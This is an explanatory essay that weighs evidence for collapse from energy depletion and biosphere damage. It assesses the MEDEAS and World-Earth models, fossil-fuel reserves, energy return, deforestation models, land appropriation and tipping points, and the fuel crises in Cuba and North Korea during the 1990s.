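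In MEDEAS, a third of cars and other four-wheeled household vehicles also still run on oil in 2100. Electric cars already made up about a quarter of new car sales in 2025, according to *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). If cars need less oil, more is left for other uses, which weakens the model's main energy constraint.

The climate assumption matters even more. At 1.75 °C of warming, damage in MEDEAS cancels each year's expected growth, so after a decade people are 18% poorer than they would otherwise have been. DICE assumes less damage than that even at 6 °C. Capellán-Pérez and colleagues chose 1.75 °C because many scientists consider warming of 1.5–2 °C dangerous, which is a reasonable warning but not a measure of lost income. They varied 72 inputs in 1,000 further runs and found the results fairly stable, but all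 the runs used the same equations.

### Reserves and resources

Reserves are the fuel in known deposits that companies can extract profitably with existing technology. Resources are further deposits that are too expensive or difficult to extract now, or that geologists expect but have not yet confirmed. The *Statistical Review of World Energy*, which the Energy Institute now publishes, gives these reserves for the end of 2020. The energy and carbon figures are approximate conversions.

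| | Reserves | Energy, EJ | Carbon, GtC | Years at 2020 production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 1,732 billion barrels | 10,000 | 200 | 54 |
| Gas | 188 trillion m³ | 7,000 | 100 | 49 |
| Coal | 1,074 billion tonnes | 23,000 | 600 | 139 |
| Total | | 40,000 | 900 | |

The World-Earth model assumes a fossil-fuel deposit of 1,500 GtC before industrialisation. This is reasonable if it refers to reserves, because today's reserves plus the roughly 500 GtC burned since 1850 come to about 1,400 GtC. The extended model's figure of 1,125 GtC in 2000 also fits, because people have burned a little over 200 GtC since then, which leaves about 900 GtC, close to today's reserves.

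In 2014 the IPCC estimated that resources, mostly coal, contain 8,500–13,600 GtC in addition to reserves. It also gave a higher range for reserves, 1,000–1,900 GtC, mainly because it counted more gas from shale and other unconventional sources. Much of the coal lies too deep or in seams too thin to be worth mining, and Capellán-Pérez and colleagues cite recent studies suggesting that coal estimates are much too high. But if even a tenth of the resources became usable, the remaining fuel would roughly double.

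In 1990 the world had about 1,000 billion barrels of oil reserves. People pumped more than 800 billion barrels over the next 30 years, and reserves still grew by about 70%. Dividing reserves by yearly use therefore doesn't give the date when oil will run out. However, much of the increase came from Venezuelan heavy oil and Canadian oil sands, which take more energy to extract and process than ordinary crude.

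### Why cost rises before the fuel runs out

As in World3, extraction gets harder as the best deposits run out. Later supplies come from deeper wells, smaller fields or poorer seams, so each barrel or tonne takes more equipment and energy to produce. Output from an oil field also falls long before the field is empty, because pressure drops and the remaining oil flows more slowly.

Researchers use the energy return to measure how much energy a source delivers for each unit of energy people use to obtain it. The share of the delivered energy left for society is 1 − 1/return.

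| Energy return | Share left for society |
|---|---|
| 30:1 | 97% |
| 12:1 | 92% |
| 6:1 | 83% |
| 3:1 | 67% |
| 2:1 | 50% |
| 1:1 | none |

A fall in the energy return from 30:1 to 12:1 hardly reduces the energy that society gets, but a fall from 3:1 to 2:1 cuts it by a quarter. At 1:1, a deposit is useless as a source of energy however much it still holds. A falling return also speeds up depletion. When the return drops from 12:1 to 6:1, people have to extract 10% more to get the same net energy.

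Delannoy and colleagues estimated in 2021 that producing oil and other liquid fuels already took 15.5% of the energy in them, a return of about 6.5:1, and that the share would reach half by 2050. They calculated that net energy from oil would peak around 2024, about ten years before total production. The 2050 estimate depends on extrapolating the rise in the energy needed for production over another three decades.

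### The dispute over solar and wind

Energy returns depend on where researchers measure them. Brockway and colleagues found in 2019 that fossil fuels return about 30 units of energy per unit invested when measured at the mine or well, but only about 6 when measured as delivered energy such as petrol and electricity. Comparing coal at the mine with electricity from a solar panel therefore makes coal look much better than it is.

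Estimates for solar have differed even more. Ferroni and Hopkirk argued in 2016 that panels in Switzerland return only 0.8 units of energy for each unit invested. They included the energy used to provide labour and capital, which most studies of other energy sources leave out. Raugei and colleagues replied in 2017 that the study also used outdated data and counted some energy inputs twice, and that the true return was about ten times as high.

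Aramendia and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to useful energy, such as motion, light and heat in a room. A petrol engine wastes most of its fuel's energy as heat, while an electric motor wastes little. The study put the useful return on fossil fuels at about 3.5:1. Renewable electricity needs a return of 4.6:1 at delivery to match that, and the study found that solar and wind exceed this even after allowing for their variable output.

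MEDEAS gives a less favourable result for the whole energy system, where the energy return falls from 12:1 to between 6:1 and 8:1 by 2100. Capellán-Pérez and colleagues calculate that society would then need 5–12% more energy to get the same net energy. They cite two estimates of the minimum return for a complex industrial society, 5:1 and 10:1, and the projected values fall between them. The extra demand matters, but in their model it has a much smaller effect than fuel shortages or climate damage.

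Part of the fall in energy return is temporary, because a wind or solar farm needs most of its energy input before it starts to produce. Suppose a panel takes 2.5 years to generate as much energy as was used to make it. If the number of panels grows by 10% a year, building new ones uses a quarter of the output of the existing ones. At 40% a year, it uses all of it. The Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems estimates that modern panels take roughly one year, so a rapid expansion can still supply energy to the rest of society. Recent evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that solar and wind return too little energy to run an industrial society. The cost of storing energy from one season to the next is less certain.

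### How far the change has gone

Fossil fuels supplied about 87% of the world's energy in 2024, according to the Energy Institute. The IEA's figure is closer to 80%, partly because it includes the firewood and other traditional biomass that poor households burn. Solar provided about 7% of the world's electricity that year and wind 8%, according to Ember, but electricity is only about a fifth of the energy users consume. At the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, countries failed to agree on a goal of raising that share to 35% by 2035.

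So far, the world as a whole has mostly added renewables to fossil fuel instead of replacing it. Solar alone met more than a quarter of the increase in world energy demand in 2025, according to the IEA, but fossil-fuel emissions also reached a record that year.

The 2025 edition of the IEA's yearly *World Energy Outlook* contains several scenarios. In the one where governments carry out their stated policies, coal use is already at or near its peak, oil use peaks around 2030 and gas use peaks by 2035 (Evans and Nam, 2025, *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*). In another, which includes only policies already in force, fossil-fuel use rises by 13% by 2050 (Fortune, 2025).

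Analysts disagree about which scenario is more realistic. Ember's *Ignore the fossil noise, the electrotech revolution is happening* (2025) argues that the second depends on unrealistic assumptions about renewables and electric vehicles. *The return of realism in global oil forecasts*, from the US think tank NCEA, treats it as the more realistic baseline. IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* points out that the IEA offers neither scenario as a forecast. Renewables grow faster than any other source in all of the IEA's scenarios. The recent growth of solar power and electric cars supports Ember's view of the direction of change, but energy demand is also growing, so the date of the peak remains uncertain.

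Oil can run short while plenty remains in the ground. In 2026, war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand forecast again as Hormuz remains shut* (CNA, 2026) reports that in August the IEA sharply cut its forecast of that year's oil demand because supplies were short and high prices deterred buyers.

Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, reports that many countries now see electrification as a way to make their energy supply more secure. The IEA thinks that carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025 and that renewables will become the largest energy source in the early 2040s. Its main scenarios have changed little from the previous year. The additional response to the crisis could cut oil demand by about a further 4% by 2035, according to The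 Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*.

### Uses that are hard to replace

Capellán-Pérez and colleagues saw no realistic large-scale alternative to liquid fuel for aircraft and ships, and they left battery-powered heavy trucks out of the model. The omission of trucks is out of date, since manufacturers now sell them in large numbers, especially in China. Long flights are still hard to electrify because batteries weigh far too much for the energy they hold. Fuel made from plants or from hydrogen and captured carbon can power aircraft and ships, but it costs more than fossil fuel, and plant fuel also needs land.

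Some industries use fossil fuel as a material as well as a source of energy. Most steelmakers use coal to remove oxygen from iron ore, and fertiliser plants get hydrogen from natural gas or coal. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity can replace fossil fuel in both processes, but only a small part of either industry uses it. Plastics need a source of carbon, and cement kilns need very high temperatures.

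These uses make it harder to stop using fossil fuel entirely, but they don't mean that civilisation will soon run short of it. Aircraft and ships use about 12 million barrels of oil a day, a little over a tenth of all oil use. If they were the only users, today's oil reserves would last nearly 400 years.

### Will people stop before the fuel runs out?

If fossil fuel use falls by a fixed percentage every year, the total that people will burn from now on equals present yearly use divided by that percentage. Starting from the 2025 rate of 10.4 GtC a year, people would burn about 350 GtC more if use fell by 3% a year, well under half of the 900 GtC in reserves. Any steady decline faster than about 1.2% a year would leave some of the reserves in the ground.

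The required rate is only about 0.7% a year for coal, but about 2% for oil and gas. If oil use stayed level until 2030, it would then have to fall by around 2.6% a year to leave any of the 2020 reserves unused. New discoveries and better technology would lower that rate.

Coal, which holds about two-thirds of the carbon in fossil-fuel reserves, is therefore the fuel people are most likely to abandon. They may well burn most of the oil and gas that is cheap to extract. Even if fossil-fuel use rose 13% by 2050, people would burn about 280 GtC by then, less than a third of present reserves.

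Fossil fuels look unlikely to run out completely as long as renewables keep getting cheaper and countries can keep building and connecting them. A shortage of affordable oil is more plausible, particularly if investment in new wells falls faster than demand. Climate damage is a nearer danger than running out of fuel, since the IEA still expects at least 2.4 °C of warming this century, according to Evans.

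## Forest and farmland limits: the evidence for a biosphere collapse

Even if fossil fuels never run out, people could still take too much from forests and soils. The best-known estimate of this danger comes from Bologna and Aquino (2020), who gave humanity less than a 10% chance of avoiding a catastrophic fall in population in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*. The claim returned to the news in August 2026, in articles such as IBTimes UK's *Scientists Issue Grim Warning Over End of Civilisation* (2026).

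### The source of the 10% figure

The model has two stocks, people (N) and square kilometres of forest (R):

- change in N = r × N × (1 − N / (β × R))
- change in R = r′ × R × (1 − R / Rc) − a × N × R

The forest equation has the same form as the one in Brander and Taylor's Easter Island model. In the population equation, β is the number of people a square kilometre of forest can support. The population grows by up to 1% a year (r). The forest regrows by up to 0.1% a year (r′) towards its original area of 60 million km² (Rc), of which about 40 million km² remain. The clearing constant a is 10⁻¹², so six billion people cut down 0.6% of the forest each year. Bologna and Aquino derived this rate from the 2.3 million km² of forest lost worldwide between 2000 and 2012.

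As the forest shrinks, it can support fewer people. The population peaks when it reaches this falling limit, and Bologna and Aquino treat that peak as the point of no return. Starting from 2000, the peak comes after 22 years if β is 170 and after 130 years if β is 700.

The odds come from a third equation, for technology, in which energy use doubles every two years except during random pauses, like the number of transistors on a chip under Moore's law. In the model, humanity avoids collapse if its energy use reaches the sun's total output before the population peaks. The paper does not explain how this would make up for the lost forests.

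To reach that level, energy use would have to grow by a factor of 40 trillion, which takes about 91 years without pauses. If β is 170, people have only 22 years, so their chance is zero. If β is 700, the result depends on how long the pauses are. Actual energy use has been growing by roughly 2% a year, and at that rate the same increase would take more than 1,500 years. The 10% figure is therefore the chance of capturing all the sun's energy within little more than a century, and it has little to do with forests.

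A follow-up paper, *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability* (Aquino and Bologna, 2021), assumes that the population growth rate falls by 1.7% a year, in line with the trend since 1960. This raises the chance of avoiding collapse from 10–20% to more than 90% when β is 700, but the chance stays very low when β is below 600.

### The forest model and the data

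Bologna and Aquino considered 170 the more realistic value of β. At that value, the remaining forest can support 6.8 billion people, fewer than the 7.5 billion alive when they wrote. The simulated population peaks at about six billion around 2022, the year the real population passed eight billion.

The figure of 170 is an estimate of the Earth's capacity, ten billion people, divided by the original area of forest. The estimate comes from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who calculated how many vegetarians the world's cropland could feed. Farmers created much of that cropland by clearing forest, so clearing can increase the food supply up to a point, whereas in the model any loss of forest means fewer people.

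The clearing rate is also too high, because it leaves out trees that grow back. *Global land-use intensity and anthropogenic emissions exhibit symbiotic and explosive behavior* gives a net loss of 178 million hectares between 1990 and 2020. The 2025 forest assessment by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) found a slower net loss for the most recent decade.

| Measure of forest loss | Period | km² a year | Time to clear 40 million km² |
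|---|---|---|---|
| Tree loss, ignoring regrowth | 2000–2012 | 192,000 | 210 years |
| Net loss of forest area | 1990–2020 | 59,000 | 670 years |
| Net loss of forest area | 2015–2025 | 41,000 | 970 years |

A satellite study by Song and colleagues (2018), which Bologna and Aquino cite, found that the world's tree cover grew by about 7% between 1982 and 2016. But net figures don't show how much old forest was lost. In 2024 the tropics lost a record 67,000 km² of primary forest, much of it to fire, and new plantations elsewhere store less carbon and shelter fewer species than primary forest.

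The modelled fall is not especially fast either. Solving the equations step by step with β at 700 gives a peak of a little over ten billion people. The population then takes about 130 years to fall back to six billion, roughly as long as it took to grow from six billion to the peak, and eventually settles near one billion. Bologna and Aquino expected a real decline to be more chaotic, which is plausible, but nothing in their equations would make it so.

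### A dangerous middle range of farming intensity

Models that track the state of the land can give the conditions for collapse instead of its odds. *Agricultural land use and the sustainability of social-ecological systems*, by Bengochea Paz, Henderson and Loreau, divides land into natural, farmed and degraded areas. In the model, people clear natural land to meet demand for food, and farmland gradually degrades. Degraded land recovers where it borders natural land, because plants and animals can return from there. It can also spread, as a desert does at its edge.

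Let n and d be the shares of natural and degraded land, and let i be the intensity of farming, from 0 to 1. Without any clearing, natural land changes as follows:

change in n = r × n × √d − s × i × d × √n

Here r is the rate of recovery and s the rate at which degradation spreads. The square roots represent the length of the border between the two kinds of land. Natural land shrinks even if people stop clearing it when

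n / d < (i × s / r)²

If both rates are 1 and the intensity is 0.5, this threshold is a quarter. Once the area of natural land falls below a quarter of the area of degraded land, the whole landscape becomes degraded and the population dies out. If land recovers twice as fast, the threshold is one-sixteenth.

Bengochea Paz and colleagues assume that more intensive farming needs less clearing per person but damages the land more. With both rates at 1, society lasts if the intensity is below 0.41 or above 0.73, and collapses at most values in between. It lasts at low intensity because farming feeds few people and does little damage, and at high intensity because farming needs little land, even though it does a lot of damage. At an intensity of 0.5, each person's demand still clears land at more than half the maximum rate, and the worn-out fields are degraded enough to spread.

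The dangerous range of farming intensity disappears if land recovers quickly enough. Otherwise, a society that gradually intensifies its farming has to pass through this range, and could get stuck there if technical progress stalls. The model keeps intensity constant in each run, so it doesn't show how quickly a society would need to pass through.

The model also can't show where the world is now, because its rates don't describe actual land. Growth looks the same at first under every strategy, so the early years give no warning. *How ecological feedbacks between human population and land cover influence sustainability*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, describes a model with the same feature. In that model, the turning point often comes at about 38% of the world's ice-free land.

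Moretti, Loreau and Benzaquen (2025), in *A Global Systems Perspective on Food Demand, Deforestation and Agricultural Sustainability*, fitted a related model to world trends since 1960. In their model, damage to ecosystems reduces yields, so farmers need more land, which causes further damage. Food demand follows a preset path, so the model can show growing pressure on land but not a population that shrinks in response.

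### When efficiency prevents collapse

Lopes and Fontanari (2018), in *Influence of technological progress and renewability on the sustainability of ecosystem engineers*, used the same three kinds of land and reached a more hopeful result. Time in their model runs in generations. A share δ of the farmland degrades in each generation, and a share ρ of the degraded land becomes natural again. A small population can survive and grow if

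α × (r − 1) > δ

Here α measures how well a small number of people can turn natural land into farmland, and r is the largest factor by which the population can grow in a generation. If r is 4 and δ is 0.15, α must be more than 0.05. One line of the paper has the condition the wrong way round.

If ρ is only 0.005, degraded land takes 200 generations to recover on average, and many of the surviving populations boom and crash endlessly. Their density can fall as low as 10⁻¹⁰, which would be a single person if a density of 1 stood for ten billion people, so a real population would die out. Raising α can end these cycles. At low α, clearing land takes many people, so it probably happens in bursts, whereas more efficient people can clear it steadily even in small numbers.

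In the World-Earth model, by contrast, higher productivity destroys the forest. The results differ because greater efficiency doesn't increase demand in Lopes and Fontanari's model, where a unit of farmland supports the same number of people and wears out at the same rate whatever the technology. Lopes and Fontanari acknowledge leaving out the Jevons effect, in which using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper and so increases its use.

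The two land models also treat recovery differently. In Lopes and Fontanari's model, degraded land recovers at a fixed rate ρ even if no natural land is left, so collapse is permanent only if ρ is zero. In the model by Bengochea Paz and colleagues, degraded land recovers only if there is natural land nearby. Both kinds of land exist. Forest returned to much of New England's abandoned farmland within about a century, but salt can keep irrigated land barren for much longer.

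### How much plant growth people take

Land plants take in 110–120 GtC a year through photosynthesis and turn about 57 GtC of it into new growth, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) is the share of plant growth that people harvest or prevent through land use. Haberl (2014) recommends using it to estimate the maximum biomass the biosphere can supply.

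Krausmann and colleagues calculated in 2013 that human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) rose from 6.9 GtC a year in 1910 to 14.8 GtC in 2005, or from 13% to 25% of the plant growth that would occur without land use. Per person, it fell from about 3.9 tonnes of carbon a year to 2.3. Coal and oil had replaced much of the firewood, and farmers had raised their yields, partly with fertiliser made from natural gas. Fossil fuel has therefore spared land as well as helping to feed more people.

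Replacing fossil fuel with biomass would reverse this saving. Fossil fuels supply roughly 500 exajoules of energy a year, while a year's plant growth on land contains about 1,860. To replace the fuel, people would need another 27% of this growth, which would bring their total share to about half. Much of the remainder is in roots, which are hard to harvest. Krausmann and colleagues expected HANPP to reach 27–29% by 2050 if recent trends continued, but up to 44% if countries grew large amounts of biomass for energy.

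Countries can also reduce the pressure from the demand side. Wang et al. (2024), in *Demand-side insights for steering human appropriation of net primary production*, recommend restructuring supply chains and sharing farm technology.

### The harvest limit in the World-Earth model

The constants that Nitzbon and colleagues printed for the World-Earth model imply that, with air and ocean in balance, the land can sustain a harvest of at most about 3.5 GtC a year. If the forest state and the threshold lie where the paper puts them, the limit is only about 1.5 GtC a year. Rounding could explain the difference.

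| | GtC a year |
|---|---|
| Largest sustainable harvest, from the reported forest state and threshold | 1.5 |
| Largest sustainable harvest, from the printed constants | 3.5 |
| Harvest by the model's own formula, for 6.1 billion people | 9 |
| Estimated real harvest around 2000 | 8 |

The real harvest, as estimated in a 2007 study by Haberl and colleagues, is more than twice the model's higher limit, yet the land as a whole has been gaining carbon in recent decades. The modelled biosphere is therefore much more fragile than the real one, mainly because the model counts the entire harvest as a loss on top of natural decay. Under the higher limit, the real land could hold its carbon only if no more than about 40% of the harvest were a loss beyond natural decay.

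Permanent changes in land use are a better measure of how much carbon the land actually loses. They release a little over 1 GtC a year, which is within both limits. The World-Earth model can still illustrate how overharvesting and warming might reinforce each other, but not how close the world is to that point.

### The state of the land's carbon

Land holds roughly 2,480 gigatonnes of carbon (GtC), with about 450 GtC in plants and the rest in soil. Erb and colleagues estimated in 2018 that plants would hold about 916 GtC if people did not use the land. By this estimate, people have removed about half of the world's plant carbon over thousands of years without setting off a global collapse. This suggests that any threshold for collapse is not close to the natural state, but the loss has also left a much smaller reserve.

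The land now absorbs roughly 2–3 GtC a year, before subtracting the losses from land-use change. Much of this uptake comes from carbon fertilisation, the extra plant growth caused by more carbon dioxide in the air. In the World-Earth model, a rise in carbon dioxide from 376 to 550 parts per million would increase photosynthesis by 21%, leaving aside the effect of warming. In field experiments with the same rise, young forests grew about 23% more, which is close to the model's figure.

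Old forests respond less to extra carbon dioxide. In an Australian experiment, mature eucalyptus trees took in 12% more carbon but didn't store more, probably because the soil was short of phosphorus. This is consistent with the land's total uptake, which has been flat since 2000. If uptake weakens further, the land could start losing carbon even if the harvest doesn't increase.

Studies published in 2025 found that Africa's forests lost more plant matter than they gained between 2010 and 2017, and that the trunks and branches of Australia's tropical rainforests had become a net source of carbon.

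In *Breaching planetary boundaries* (2025), Stenzel and colleagues used a vegetation model to map human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) and a measure of ecological disruption for every year since 1600. They found that 60% of the world's land is outside its local safe zone and 38% is at high risk, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's release, *60 percent of the world’s land area is in a precarious state*. In 1900 the figures were already 37% and 14%.

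These zones are precautionary limits, not points at which land stops producing. Much of Europe's farmland lies outside them and still gives high yields with fertiliser and machinery. The study is good evidence that ecosystems are losing their ability to regulate carbon, water and nutrients, but weak evidence of an approaching desert state.

### The dispute over a planetary threshold

Barnosky and colleagues argued in *Approaching a state shift in Earth's biosphere* (2012) that the whole biosphere might have a threshold beyond which it changes abruptly. Once people have altered 50% to 90% of a small ecosystem's area, the rest can change abruptly too. The researchers estimated that people had converted 43% of the world's land. If land use per person stayed the same, the share would reach 50% by about 2025.

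The population has grown as projected, but farmland has not. According to the FAO, farmland covers a little over a third of the land, and its area has hardly changed since 2000 because higher yields have met most of the extra demand. The world has not approached the threshold on the projected schedule, although this doesn't refute the idea that one exists.

Brook and colleagues replied in *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* (2013) that a single threshold for all land is unlikely. For all land to change at once, ecosystems would have to face similar pressures and respond in similar ways, or a change in one would have to spread to the others. But warming kills trees in some places and lets them grow in others, and oceans separate the continents. If 100 regions had thresholds spread evenly between 1 °C and 5 °C of warming, each additional tenth of a degree would push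 only two or three past their thresholds, so the global total would change gradually even though each region changed suddenly.

The atmosphere is the strongest link between regions, because carbon released by one forest warms all the others. The World-Earth model includes this link but treats all land as a single forest, which makes a planetary threshold possible. The link's actual strength depends on how much carbon a regional collapse would release.

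The Amazon is the most important case. Its trees return much of the rain to the air, and the wind carries it further inland, so clearing one area can dry out another. Lovejoy and Nobre suggested in 2018 that large parts of the forest could turn into savanna once deforestation reached 20–25%. It has reached about 17% so far. Flores and colleagues (2024) estimated that by 2050, 10–47% of the forest will face combined stresses, such as drought, heat and fire, that could cause a lasting change. The wide range shows how uncertain the threshold is. Clearing has slowed in Brazil, where the official figure for the year to July 2025 was the lowest in 11 years, but warming and drought continue.

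According to a 2022 review by Armstrong McKay and colleagues, losing about 40% of the Amazon forest would release about 30 GtC (roughly three years of present fossil-fuel emissions) and warm the planet by about 0.1 °C. Losing that much forest would be a disaster for South America and would make other regional changes slightly more likely, but it could hardly turn the rest of the world's land into desert. The evidence therefore supports Brook and colleagues on the planet as a whole, and Barnosky and colleagues on the risk of abrupt change within regions.

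### Has the population already passed the Earth's capacity?

Overshoot can occur without a sudden threshold. Corey Bradshaw and colleagues argued in 2026 that the world's population already exceeds the number the Earth can support indefinitely, which they estimated at about 2.5 billion. They compared the population's size with its growth rate over about two centuries. Until the middle of the twentieth century, growth tended to speed up as the population rose. Growth has slowed since the 1960s, and they calculated that the population would peak at around 12 billion if this trend continued.

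A simple check gives a similar peak. The world's population grew by about 2.1% a year in the mid-1960s, when it was 3.3 billion, and now grows by about 0.85% a year, at 8.2 billion. If the growth rate kept falling linearly as the population rose, it would reach zero at about 11.5 billion.

Population growth has slowed because families have fewer children, which is not evidence of a natural limit. A shortage of food or land should have caused more deaths, but life expectancy has increased by about 20 years since the mid-1960s, and food per person has grown. The figure of 12 billion is therefore a projection of social change. The estimate of 2.5 billion depends on how much each person consumes and how much damage to nature is acceptable.

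Estimates of how many people the Earth can support have varied widely. The biologist Joel Cohen collected dozens of them in 1995, ranging from less than one billion to more than a trillion. Bengochea Paz and colleagues cite his warning that the limits change over time and that some may still be unknown.

Rising living standards do not rule out overshoot. The ecological footprint, the best-known attempt to measure it, compares the productive land and sea that people use with the area available. By this measure, humanity uses about 1.8 Earths. Around 60% of the footprint is the forest that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide emissions, mostly from fossil fuel. Food, timber and all other uses take about 0.7 of an Earth, so most of the measured overshoot comes from burning fossil fuel and would disappear if solar and wind power replaced the fuel.

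## Countries that lost their fuel supply, and rebuilding without it

No industrial society has yet used up its fossil fuel, but Cuba and North Korea lost much of their fuel supply within a few years, when the Soviet Union broke up and its exports of cheap oil to them ended. These two cases are the closest we have to a real test of how people respond. Cubans went hungry but avoided famine, while hundreds of thousands of North Koreans died of it.

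### Cuba's "Special Period"

Cuba's oil imports from the Soviet Union, and later Russia, fell 86%, from 13.3 million tonnes in 1989 to 1.8 million in 1992. The fuel available to Cubans fell by less, because their government had been reselling part of the oil abroad. EcoSur's *Special Period*, an account of the Cuban experience, describes a cut of more than 50% in the oil supply.

Cuban farming depended on imported fuel, fertiliser, pesticides and tractor parts. SourceWatch's *Special Period in Time of Peace* reports that farm output in 1994 was 54% below its 1989 level, with especially large losses in sugar and tobacco. *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans*, a review, cites surveys in two Cuban cities in which average intake fell from 2,899 kilocalories a day in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993.

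Poor diets caused anaemia in pregnant women and infants, and an epidemic of optic neuropathy, a nerve disease that damages sight. Tuberculosis and deaths from infections also increased, according to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*. Yet Dunning (2001) found that infant mortality fell from about eleven deaths per 1,000 births in 1990 to six in 2000.

Cubans also lost an average of 12 pounds (about 5 kg), and they walked and cycled more because the buses had stopped running. Deaths from heart disease fell by a third and deaths from diabetes by half, according to *How Cubans' Health Improved When Their Economy Collapsed*. The review dates these declines to 1997–2002, several years after the worst shortages, so weight loss is a plausible but uncertain cause.

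Cuban farmers gradually learned to manage with fewer imported chemicals. According to Monthly Review's *The Paradox of Cuban Agriculture* (2012), food production per head grew by 4.2% a year from 1996 to 2005, the best record in Latin America and the Caribbean. Ten years of growth at that rate would raise output by about half, but after a fall of 54%, output would still be around 30% below its old level.

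### How North Korea's farms failed

North Korea was an industrial country in 1990. It used more than twice as much energy per person as China, and most of its people lived in cities. It had plenty of coal but no oil or gas. Williams, Von Hippel and Hayes (2000), in *Fuel and Famine*, traced what happened when Russian oil deliveries fell by 90%.

| | 1990 | Later in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Oil imports | 3.1 million tonnes | about 40% of that (1996) |
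| Electricity generated | 46 billion kWh | 24 billion kWh (1996) |
| Diesel used on farms | 120,000 tonnes | 25,000–35,000 tonnes |
| Fertiliser, by nutrient content | 600,000–800,000 tonnes made at home | 160,000 tonnes, mostly aid and imports (1999) |
| Coal per rural household | 2.6 tonnes | 1.6 tonnes |
| Grain harvest | 8 million tonnes | 2.5 million tonnes (1996) |

Oil had supplied only about a tenth of North Korea's energy, but total use of commercial energy (everything except wood and crop waste) fell by half because one shortage caused others. Trains and trucks had too little fuel and power to deliver coal, so factories could not make steel or spare parts, and without parts the trains and mines broke down. Floods in 1995 and 1996 filled coal mines with water and damaged hydroelectric turbines. This was much closer to MEDEAS, where the scarcest form of energy limits output, than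 to the World-Earth model, where people switch fuels at once.

Farming ran short of fertiliser, working machinery and water at the same time. Fertiliser factories needed coal as both fuel and raw material, as well as five billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. When the factories stopped, fields received only 20–30% of their normal nutrients, which Williams and colleagues considered the largest single cause of the poor harvests. About 80% of farm machinery stood idle, so people did the work by hand, which took at least 300 million extra hours a year and increased the amount of food they needed. Rice was irrigated with electric pumps, but three major pumping stations averaged nearly 600 power cuts a year, and crops got about a quarter less water than they needed.

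The 1996 harvest was about half of what the population needed for subsistence. Many hospitals had no heating in winter, and some could not boil water for patients to drink.

### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of more than ten. The North Korean government puts it at 225,000 to 235,000. According to the Wilson Center, Andrew Natsios, an American aid official, thought 2.5 to 3.5 million was reasonably accurate because 10–19% of the people had died in places whose records he could use. Those places may have suffered more than the rest of the country.

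Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012), in *Demographic Changes in North Korea (1993-2008)*, worked out how many births and deaths could account for the change in population between the 1993 and 2008 censuses. They concluded that the famine killed between 240,000 and 420,000 people, or 1–2% of the population. For the whole period from 1993 to 2008, they attributed 600,000 to 850,000 deaths to economic decline. Their method relies on government censuses, but it covers the whole population, which makes it more convincing than an extrapolation from a few towns. The Association for Asian Studies' *North Korea's 1990s Famine in Historical Perspective* gives 600,000 to one million deaths as more likely.

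Even by the highest estimate, the famine fell far short of ending a civilisation. The government and the cities survived, but the country never regained its fuel supply. *Laying the Foundations of DPRK Energy Security* (von Hippel and Hayes, 2021) estimates that in 2019 its oil imports and its output of coal and electricity were still only about a third of their 1990 levels. Yet the population grew between the two censuses. People eventually adapted to having much less fuel, at a low standard of living, but not quickly enough to prevent the famine.

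### Separating fuel from trade and policy

Both countries lost more than fuel. Cuba's foreign trade fell by about 80%, and it had imported roughly half of its food. If food imports had fallen by 75%, as total imports did, Cubans would have lost about 38% of their food even if their own farms had been unaffected. That is nearly all of the estimated 40% fall in the energy content of the food supply. The government probably protected food imports better than this, so the failure of local farming must have contributed too, but it is hard to blame the hunger on the loss of fuel alone.

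Cuba lost income as well as oil. Soviet subsidies had been worth about a fifth of its national income, and resold oil had earned twice as much hard currency as sugar, according to *The Special Period*. The United States tightened its embargo in the same years, which made these losses harder to replace.

In North Korea, money was the main obstacle to buying more fuel. Williams and colleagues calculated that the missing farm diesel would have cost about $27 million a year. Fertiliser, electricity, coal and diesel for the whole countryside would have cost about $330 million, close to what other countries were spending on food aid. The world had plenty of oil to sell, but North Korea had few exports, had defaulted on earlier loans, and faced American sanctions.

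Researchers disagree about what started the famine. The Association for Asian Studies names the August 1995 floods, which may have covered a quarter of the rice paddies, as the immediate cause. The U.S. Institute of Peace dates the start several years earlier, when the Soviet Union and China sharply reduced supplies of subsidised food, equipment and oil. The two views are compatible, because farms that already lacked fuel and fertiliser were less likely to recover from a flood.

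Government choices made the shortage worse. The army's diesel use fell only from 200,000 tonnes to 160,000, while farms lost more than 70% of theirs. Half of the army's remaining diesel would have covered the lower estimate of the farms' shortfall, though farms would still have been short of fertiliser. Natsios blamed a cut in farmers' rations, after which farmers hoarded grain and the state's food distribution collapsed. Ration cards were valid only in a person's home town, so people who left to look for food lost their right to rations.

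Cuba's government maintained health care and social security through the crisis. The climate also helped, because Cubans need no heating and can grow food all year. The comparison suggests that lost fuel and trade caused the hunger in both countries, and that policy, climate and floods largely determined whether it became a famine. Two cases are too few to measure how much each factor contributed.

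### Did people turn to wood?

In the World-Earth run with heavy biomass use, people would roughly double their harvest from the land if fossil fuel suddenly vanished. Rural North Koreans also burned more wood and crop waste during their country's fuel crisis, but the estimated increase is much smaller. Williams and colleagues put total rural biomass use at 22.7 million tonnes a year before the crisis and 24.0 million during it. Rural homes used 10% more biomass and 40% less coal. These percentages are so exact that they look like assumptions rather than measurements. If they are roughly right, the extra biomass replaced most of the missing coal in rural homes but hardly any of the energy that industry and transport had lost.

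North Korea's forests shrank by more than the extra firewood use suggests. Government figures show a fall from 8.3 to 7.6 million hectares during the famine, according to Scientific American's *With Widespread Deforestation, North Korea Faces an Environmental Crisis*. *Integrating local ecological knowledge and remote sensing reveals patterns and drivers* (Elves-Powell, Dolan and colleagues, 2024) combined satellite images with the recollections of former residents and found that clearing shifted towards the more forested north in the mid-1990s, where people cut trees for fuel, income and cropland. Much of the cleared land across the country became fields or grassland.

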